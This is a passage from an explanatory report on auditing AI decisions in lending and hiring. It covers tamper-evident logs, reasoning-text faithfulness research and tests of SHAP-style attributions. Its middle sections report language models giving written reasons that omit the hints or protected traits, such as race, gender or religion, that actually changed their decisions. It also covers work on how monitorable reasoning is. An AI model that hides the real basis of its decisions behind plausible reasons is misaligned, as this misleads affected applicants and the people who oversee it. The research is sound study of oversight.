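Changing the score changes that entry's hash, which no longer matches the hash used in the next entry. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recompute every later hash. Someone with full control of the log could do that, or delete the most recent entries without breaking the chain. The lender can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to an outside party.

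Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels: none, logs that only accept new entries, hash chains, and digital signatures that outsiders can check. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident records. The paper cites Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason to leave out such records.

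A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the company wrote it. If the credit bureau sent the wrong person's file, the chain preserves the mistake.

### Retention and privacy

Traces are risky to keep because the content needed for replay can be sensitive. An agent's prompts may contain payslips, and Holloran warns that a monitoring vendor may have looser access controls than the company's own database. Sensitive data can also enter a log by accident. *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank where monitoring software copied a program's startup command, including a password, onto every span and sent it to an outside vendor. Kröhling's company sells tools for finding such leaks, and the account gives no details that could identify the bank.

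*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that companies limit what each log is used for, who can read it and how long it is kept. It also recommends that they be able to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. A lender could keep versions, feature values, scores and approvals for longer than full documents and prompts. Once it deleted the documents and prompts, it could still rerun the loan model, but it couldn't recheck whether the agent had read the payslips correctly.

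Deleting an entry also breaks a hash chain. The usual solution is to store personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain, so the lender can delete the data and leave the chain intact. The lender should add a random value to the data before hashing it, and delete that value along with the data. Otherwise, someone could recover a simple fact, such as a yes-or-no flag, by hashing both possibilities and comparing each hash with the stored one.

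### Explanations added later

Some entries in a trace are written after the decision they describe. A reviewer may not write a note until the applicant complains three weeks later. An employee may later ask a language model why the agent requested a certain document. The model has no access to the computation behind the earlier run, so it infers a likely reason from whatever log the employee supplies. That inference may be sensible, but it doesn't record how the decision was made.

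A company can't later reconstruct information that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the words each agent chooses, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which passage after the logs are gone. In tests, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. But the company must already be using the method when the agents write, and the signals can't show whether anyone approved what the agents did.

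Agents often write out plans and reasons as they work, and a log can store this text with its timestamp. The timestamp rules out a story invented after a complaint, although the text may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. The lender should record the author and time of every explanation, including reason codes, and never let a later one replace an earlier one. In the applicant's trace, the lender's software produced the two reasons in the notice after the lender had refused the loan.

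## When a language model explains its own decision

A timestamp can show that a model wrote its reasoning before its answer, but not that the reasoning led to the answer. Suppose the lender uses a language model to make its decisions, and the model writes a paragraph about the applicant's heavy debts, then the word "decline". The paragraph may have led to that answer, or the model might have produced the same answer whatever the paragraph contained. Many researchers assume that the reasoning led to the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that, of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used reasoning text, 244 also treated it as a way to make models interpretable.

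### How reasoning text arises

A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. All the text so far passes through dozens of layers of calculation, which give a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model produces "decline" in the same way, and the reasoning text can affect that word because it is part of the model's input by then. But the application is also part of the input, so a fact in it can affect the decision directly, even if that fact doesn't appear in the reasoning text.

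Whether the text has to contain the reasoning depends on how many successive steps the decision takes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains that information moves through the model's layers in one direction only. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only as written text. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to use the text as working memory, but a shorter one can finish inside the layers, whatever the model writes.

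Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A model trained on thousands of credit memos might likewise write a good memo without deciding the way a loan officer does.

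This kind of tracing isn't practical for loan files. It captures only a fraction of the computation and takes hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words. Most researchers therefore change the model's inputs and compare the outputs.

### Reasoning before an answer and justification after it

A justification requested after a model has answered can't have influenced the answer. It can still be accurate if the model predicts its own behavior well, and some justifications are easy to check. If a model attributes a loan refusal to credit cards near their limits, the lender can lower the balances in the application and run it again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit an input to change their own prediction, then tests whether the prediction changes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used similar checks on earlier models in *Are self-explanations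 from Large Language Models faithful?* and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

The reasoning a language model writes before its answer only sometimes influences that answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its reasoning off after each sentence, asked for an answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

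The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less than smaller ones did, perhaps because they could answer without it.

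These results come from 2023 models, but a newer version of the test suggests that part of the written reasoning can still be unnecessary. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupted individual steps and, according to Young (2026) in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that steps had less and less influence on the answer beyond about 70% to 85% of the way through.

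### Planted hints

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit something important. To test for omissions, researchers add a hint to a question, then check whether the answer changes to match the hint and whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 and found that models followed cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, while their reasoning gave other reasons for the answer.

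In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

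Those two models are now almost two years old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, using 498 exam questions and six types of hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. By type of hint, it was lowest (35.5%) for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. The rates also depend on how researchers define an acknowledgment. Three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

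Many models now write their reasoning separately from the answer that the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched both for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
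| Neither | 11.8% |

A company that stores only the visible answer could therefore miss much of the evidence. None of 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. The true gap may be smaller, because Young's search words included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in a long text for other reasons. Some models may also have given the same wrong answer without the hint.

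Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any short explanation has to leave out most of a model's computation. Many explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did. This is a fair objection to using the hint test alone, but a refusal letter that omits the deciding factor misleads the applicant even if everything in it is true.

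### Tasks that need the text

The hints in these experiments were easy enough that a model could use them without writing about them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and the open model Qwen 3 235B math problems that they couldn't solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. One clue was an email exchange containing a riddle, and the model had to solve the riddle and add 4 to the result. A correct answer meant that the model had used the clue.

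METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. The reasoning plausibly omitted both the working and any mention of the clue in only three runs, and METR may have misclassified those. The standard was lenient, since reasoning that did the clue's arithmetic passed even if it claimed that the numbers came from a dream. But another language model that saw only the problem and the response, without the clue, detected the use of a clue 99.3% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs in which the original model had solved the problem itself.

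The models often ignored the clues, so METR had to write an unusual prompt to make them use the clues reliably. The experiment therefore shows what the text contains when a model has to work through a clue, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Most loan and hiring decisions probably resemble the easy hints, because a model can weigh three flags or skim a résumé without writing anything down. It can then produce a plausible argument for either outcome. Its written reasoning is likely to be more informative when it has to reconcile a year of bank statements with a tax return, because the answer depends on intermediate results.

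### Changing a fact in the question

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Researchers can look for it by changing a fact already in the question. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

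Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They compute two numbers for each concept in a question, such as gender or age:

- The causal effect (CE) measures how much the model's answers change, on average, when the concept changes.
- The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question, so it is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

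Suppose the lender's language model always refuses the applicant. Clearing either the debt flag or the missed-payment flag turns every refusal into an approval, while clearing the card flag changes nothing. The explanations cite the debts 90% of the time, the missed payment 30% and the nearly full cards 90%. If the lender measures CE simply as the change in the refusal rate, the CE values are 1, 1 and 0, and the EE values are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The correlation between them is −0.5, because the explanations often cite the cards, which don't affect the decision, and often omit the missed payment, which does.

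Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The samples are too small to rank the models. The plausible range for GPT-4o on the medical questions, for example, runs from 0.05 to 0.65. Individual cases are more informative. One medical question concerned a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept did, but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had little effect.

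The researchers also found explanations that hid the effect of safety training. When a question asked which of two volunteers, a rich man or a low-income man, was incompetent, the GPT models usually declined to choose and cited a lack of evidence. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth from the question, the models often chose one. A company could have this problem if its model's explanation for referring a case to a person is that the evidence is "ambiguous", when a mention of religion or disability triggered the referral.

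### Hiring decisions with silent reasoning

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models as résumé screeners. They gave each model real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview the candidate. They used several versions of each résumé, changing only names and pronouns to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

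With a simple prompt, these instructions worked and interview rates were almost equal. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favoring Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers removed the diversity-related language from the careers page. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about the direction of bias, and that the result may depend on how the employer frames the task and words the job description.

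Asking for reasoning changed the decisions but didn't make them reliably fair. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer only yes or no, text from Meta's careers page produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write a short rationale first, but returned when the prompt also required high selectivity. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone.

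Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning texts for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its longer, trained reasoning, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but none of the reasoning texts for those résumés mentioned race or gender as a factor.

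In one pair, the same résumé appeared under the names "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)". Both reasoning texts listed about 20 years of IT experience, an engineering degree, leadership roles and a mostly military background. For Williams, the text described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. For Baker, it concluded that the military background and a dated résumé format might keep him out of the top tier. Either text would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that one.

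The gap across all the résumés shows that the names and pronouns affected decisions, but it doesn't prove that they determined the outcome for this particular pair. One run of each version isn't enough to prove that, because a language model's answers and explanations vary between runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would use.

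Removing names from résumés might not solve the problem, because the models also favored candidates who listed an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, over those who listed one at Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by neutralizing the signals for race and gender inside the models. This requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

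### Loan decisions and newer models

Karvonen and Marks knew which traits to test, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for others in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their program has a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest factors that might matter. It then writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. A factor counts as a hidden influence if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the model making the decisions mentions it in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

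They applied this to seven models. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where this mention changed the decision. In one pair of applications, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan.

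Most of the effects in the hiring test were also between 3 and 5 points, and a third of all detected effects had margins of error that included zero. When a factor didn't count as a hidden influence, it was usually because the reasoning text had cited it. Still, an effect of 3.7 points would change the outcome for about 3,700 of every 100,000 applicants.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the strongest recent argument for models' explanations of themselves. They test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model predicts whether an employee will leave the company and explains why. A second model then has to guess the first one's answer for another employee who differs in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of wrong guesses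 that the explanation eliminates:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% eliminates 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's explanation of its own answer was also more useful than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

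However, some explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

Progress in AI won't necessarily make reasoning text more reliable. Korbak and colleagues call its usefulness for oversight "fragile". The text could drift from readable English if training rewards only correct answers, or become less faithful if training rewards text that looks good. New designs might also let models do more of their reasoning without words. In September 2026, *Fortune* reported safety experts' warnings that the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could make future agents harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites that report among others. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found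 that developers can train models to write more informative reasoning, but it has not yet established whether the improvement survives further training.

### Reasoning text in a case file

Reasoning text is useful for exposing mistakes. If it gives the applicant's income as $3,000 a month and the payslips show $5,000, the reviewer should reopen the case, whether or not the error caused the refusal. If the text cites a factor that the lender prohibits, the reviewer should investigate that too. But if the text doesn't mention a prohibited factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence. The file should therefore label the text as the model's output, not as the established reason for the decision.

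The lender can find out which facts mattered by changing them one at a time and running each version of the application many times. It should change facts the model's explanation cites and some the explanation omits, such as the applicant's name. The changed applications have to describe realistic applicants, unlike the impossible ones that shuffling a feature can create.

Tests on one application will miss small effects. If 96 of 100 runs end in refusal under one name and 92 under another, the difference could easily be chance. The lender also needs to test many applications in two versions each, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and count how often the decision flips in each direction. Suppose it runs 1,000 applications with and without a mention of a minority religion. The mention turns 50 refusals into approvals and 20 approvals into refusals, raising the approval rate by 3 percentage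 points. If religion had no effect, flips in each direction would be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

The lender should run these tests with the complete prompt it uses for real decisions, because the gaps Karvonen and Marks found appeared only after they added an employer's details. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the prompt or the provider changes the model.

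## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A lender can check a language model's stated reasons by changing a fact in the application and running the model again. Most tests of attributions use the same idea. If a method ranks heavy debts first, removing the debts should change the score more than removing anything else. However, the choices made in designing a test can decide which explanation passes.

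### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, the analyst removes features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and records how fast the score falls. The loan applicant scores 70. Clearing only D lowers the score to 20, clearing only L lowers it to 30, and clearing only U leaves it at 70. The interventional attributions also rank the flags D, L, U. If the lender clears them one after another in that order, the score falls from 70 to 20, then to 10, and stays there. In the reverse order, it stays at 70, then falls to 30 and then 10. The score falls more slowly, so the reverse ranking does worse on the test.

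In an insertion test, the analyst instead starts with no flags and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. With debts first, the score rises from 10 to 30, then to 70, and stays there. With card balances first and debts last, it stays at 10, then rises to 20 and finally to 70.

Clearing a flag replaces a 1 with a 0, but the analyst could replace the 1 with something else. The table shows the applicant's average score after deleting one flag, for three kinds of replacement.

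| Replacement for the deleted flag | Delete D | Delete L | Delete U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Values drawn from all applicants | 45 | 50 | 70 |
| Values drawn from applicants who match on the other two flags | 70 | 50 | 70 |

In the last row, everyone who matches the applicant on card balances also has heavy debts, so deleting D changes nothing. The missed payment now matters most, and D and U tie for second, the same ranking the conditional attributions gave. Each version of SHAP therefore passes the deletion test that fills in deleted values the same way it does, so a lender could "confirm" either one.

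Zero is also a strange replacement for many real features. An income of zero describes an extreme applicant rather than one whose income is unknown. Deleting one of two related features can also create impossible applicants, as shuffling does. In the copy of the loan model with 2D − U, clearing the applicant's debt flag lowers the score from 70 to −30, and clearing the card flag raises it to 120.

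### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A refusal letter gives only the top few reasons, so it makes sense to test those as a group. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the score disappears without the top k features, and sufficiency measures how much is lost when only those features remain:

Cₖ = f(x) − average f(x with its top k features replaced)

Sₖ = f(x) − average f(x with all but its top k features replaced)

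A good explanation has a high C and a low S. The applicant's results for one reason, with replacements drawn from all applicants, are:

| Reason given | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts | 25 | 20 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 25 |
| Nearly full cards | 0 | 37.5 |

Heavy debts are the best single reason by both measures. Nearly full cards have the worst possible result, since they explain none of the applicant's lead over the average score of 32.5.

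*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) applied these measures to 2,000 card transactions with 445 features each. The effect to be explained was the gap between a transaction's score and the average score of randomly chosen transactions. For fraudulent transactions, replacing the ten features that SHAP ranked highest removed 56% of this gap in an XGBoost model, while replacing ten random features removed about 2%. In an LSTM, a neural network that reads a card's transactions in sequence, replacing the top ten removed 38%. The rankings therefore contained real information about the models. But when Uddin kept only XGBoost's top ten features and replaced the rest, 49% of the gap was lost, so an analyst who reads ten reasons for a fraud alert sees roughly half of what produced it.

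### Infidelity

The tests so far use only the order of the features. Infidelity also checks the size of the attributions. The analyst makes many changes to the application, adds up the attributions of the changed features, and compares the total with the real change in the score. For flags that the analyst can clear, with S as the group cleared:

Infidelity = average over S of [ (sum of φᵢ for i in S) − (f(x) − f(x with S cleared)) ]²

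Lower scores are better. Suppose the lender clears flag D alone, flag L alone, or both, with equal frequency. The table compares attributions from Shapley values, using an applicant with no flags as the baseline, with attributions from removing one flag at a time.

| Cleared | Real fall in score | Shapley values (35 and 25) | One-at-a-time effects (50 and 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50 | 35 | 50 |
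| L | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| D and L | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Infidelity | | 150 | 300 |

The Shapley values score better because they match the effect of clearing the flags together. If the lender had cleared only one flag at a time, the other set would have scored a perfect 0 and the Shapley values 225. The choice of changes therefore matters as much here as the choice of replacement does in a deletion test.

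No pair of numbers has an infidelity of zero when the lender uses all three changes, because two numbers can't describe an interaction. The best pair, 40 and 30, has an infidelity of 100. An explanation with a third number, which gives 20 points to debts, 10 to the missed payment and 30 to the combination, predicts the effects of all three changes exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that one number per feature fails for some very simple functions, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid the problem.

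### Retraining after removal

A score may change after a deletion only because the altered application looks like nothing in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, short for remove and retrain, to deal with this:

1. Rank the features of every case with the attribution method.
2. Replace a share of the highest-ranked ones, such as 10% or 30%, with a constant.
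3. Train a new model on the altered data.
4. Measure how much accuracy has fallen, and repeat with larger shares.

The new model was trained on data containing the constant, so the altered cases no longer fall outside its training data. If its accuracy drops sharply, the removed features held information that it couldn't get from the remaining ones. The researchers checked the test on artificial data where they knew which features were informative, and accuracy began to fall only when they started removing those features.

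The ROAR paper acknowledges that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Drop-column importance gave debts a zero in the loan data for the same reason. ROAR is therefore better at showing which features carry information about repayment than at checking why a particular model refused someone.

The test also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three retrainings each, which required 120 trained models. Doing this on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used much smaller images. Integrated gradients did poorly in this test despite satisfying its axioms. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that ROAR has a persistent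 bias related to how blurry an attribution map is, so a poor result may partly reflect the map's appearance.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test, in two ways, methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's output. In one test, they replaced the trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the highlighted pixels before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network to memorize them. That network could do no better than guessing on new images, so its explanations should have looked very different from the original network's.

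Simple gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, failed because its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. The maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. The researchers got similar pictures from an edge detector, which finds outlines without using any model.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, the shape of a bird was still visible in the map. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately, and their rank correlation with the originals fell to about zero, which someone judging by eye would have missed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some methods that failed had done well on other measures of quality.

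The problem extends beyond images. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. In the cases they show, the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. A reader therefore can't tell from a plausible-looking bar chart whether the model behind it has learned anything, even though SHAP attributions do depend on the model and always add up to its output.

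Scrambling the model is a minimum test for an explanation tool. A lender could swap the weights on debts and missed payments in its formula and check that the reason codes change. A tool that prints "high debt payments" for everyone with D = 1, whatever the formula, would fail. But a tool that passes may still list the reasons in the wrong order.

### Models with a known answer

Researchers can also build a model whose workings they already know and check whether the explanation matches them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct map for the first network had to highlight the digit. Guided backpropagation did this, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the outcome of the scrambling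 test depends on the images and the task, so one failure is not enough to reject a method for all images and tasks.

The loan model is also a known-answer test. Its formula can be used to catch any explanation that attributes a decision to card balances or gets a sign wrong, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 30 interaction points. Even complete knowledge of a model therefore determines the correct answer to only some of the questions that attributions seem to address.

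Nobody knows in advance which features a bank's own ensemble relies on, but validators can create a test with a known answer. They could add a column of random numbers to the training data, or train a copy of the model on simulated outcomes that depend on three chosen features, and see what the bank's explanation software reports. Success on the copy is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the software is right about the real model.

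### Stability across runs

Banks retrain their models regularly, and applicants with the same record shouldn't get new reasons just because the random seed changed. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested how much feature rankings vary with the seed, using data on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan from 2005. They trained 100 XGBoost models to predict default, with identical settings but different seeds, and ranked 79 features in each by total absolute SHAP value. The models were almost equally accurate.

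Kendall's W measures agreement among rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For the 100 rankings, it was 0.9775. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. But one feature in the middle of the rankings, which recorded whether the customer was carrying a balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

These results are compatible because W summarizes the whole list, and many of the 79 features stayed near the bottom every time because they recorded rare events, such as being exactly eight months late in a particular month. Lin and Wang advise extra scrutiny before a lender uses a feature with an unstable rank in a customer's explanation. But their study ranked features for the model as a whole, so it doesn't show how often an individual customer's top four reasons would change. Retraining on new data would probably shift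 the rankings more than changing the seed.

Two versions of a 2026 fraud study show how much a stability result depends on its design. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, drew 30 random samples of 200 transactions and ranked the features in each. W was 0.99 for XGBoost but only 0.50 for an LSTM, and they advised banks to rely on the tree model's explanations. Uddin then redid the work with a different SHAP algorithm for the LSTM, stricter separation of past and future data, and several definitions of stability:

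| Source of variation | Measure | XGBoost | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models retrained with different seeds | Kendall's W | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| Repeated samples of 500 transactions | Kendall's W | 0.936 | 0.986 |
| Small random changes to the inputs | Overlap of top-ten lists | 0.654 | 0.997 |

The LSTM was now more stable than XGBoost on all three measures, and Uddin writes that the earlier conclusion does not hold under the new design. The 0.654 for XGBoost means that about two of the ten listed features changed after the researcher added noise equal to 1% of each feature's usual variation. A tree's output changes in steps, so a tiny change in a feature can push its value across a threshold and change the explanation.

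Stability is useful, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. A program that gave "low income" as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable, whatever the model's actual reasons were. In the revised study, the LSTM's explanations were more stable, while XGBoost's explanations captured more of its own fraud scores.

### When methods disagree

Uddin and Aziz also compared two SHAP programs on the same LSTM, one designed for neural networks and the other Kernel SHAP. On 200 transactions, their feature rankings had a correlation of 0.49, which means that features near the top of one list tended to be fairly high on the other, with many exceptions. The paper misinterprets this as agreement on about half of the rankings. Both programs estimate Shapley values, so a company that reports only "SHAP values" hasn't said which program it used, and that choice can affect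 the rankings. The revised study didn't repeat this comparison, and the figure comes from one model and a small sample.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions are on different scales.

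The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same direction in both. Suppose one explanation of the loan refusal lists debts first and the missed payment second, and another reverses the order. For k = 2, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

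Researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on several datasets, including the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applications. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants, so a feature near the top of one explanation tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on the German loan data, which has 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS. Some pairs agreed consistently, such as integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Neither matched the plain gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes and does not account for the size of the feature's value.

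Methods therefore often disagree because they measure different things, and a person who knows which question they are asking could choose between them. Few did in a second study, in which Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide. When Kernel SHAP was one of the disagreeing methods, they chose it about two thirds of the time.

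Choosing cases where explanation methods agree doesn't ensure that the explanations match the model. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes a score for explanation quality that gives 30% of the weight to agreement between SHAP and LIME and 20% to consistency over time. Low agreement is a useful warning that someone should look at the case, but high agreement is weaker evidence because two methods that make the same assumption about missing features can share the same mistake.

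### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't establish

Better software wouldn't remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, prove that a whole class of methods can't reliably answer some basic questions about flexible models. The class includes every method with two properties:

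- Completeness, which Shapley's axioms call efficiency: the attributions add up, so φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average f over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The problem appears with two models whose only input is the share of available card credit a person is using. The applicant uses 60%, and the baseline is someone who uses none.

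| Card use | Risk score, model A | Risk score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 |
| 60% (applicant) | 40 | 40 |
| 70% | 50 | 30 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 40 − 10 = 30 in both cases. But paying the cards down to 50% lowers the risk score by 10 points in model A and raises it by 10 in model B. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the applicant whether paying down the cards would lower or raise the score. An attribution of zero can be just as misleading, because a model's score at 60% can equal its baseline score and still change steeply around that point.

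The theorem generalizes this example under two conditions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and in another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether the score rises or falls with card use near the applicant. Let specificity be the lowest probability that they correctly recognize any rising model, and sensitivity the lowest probability that they correctly recognize any falling one. Then, whatever rule they use,

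specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

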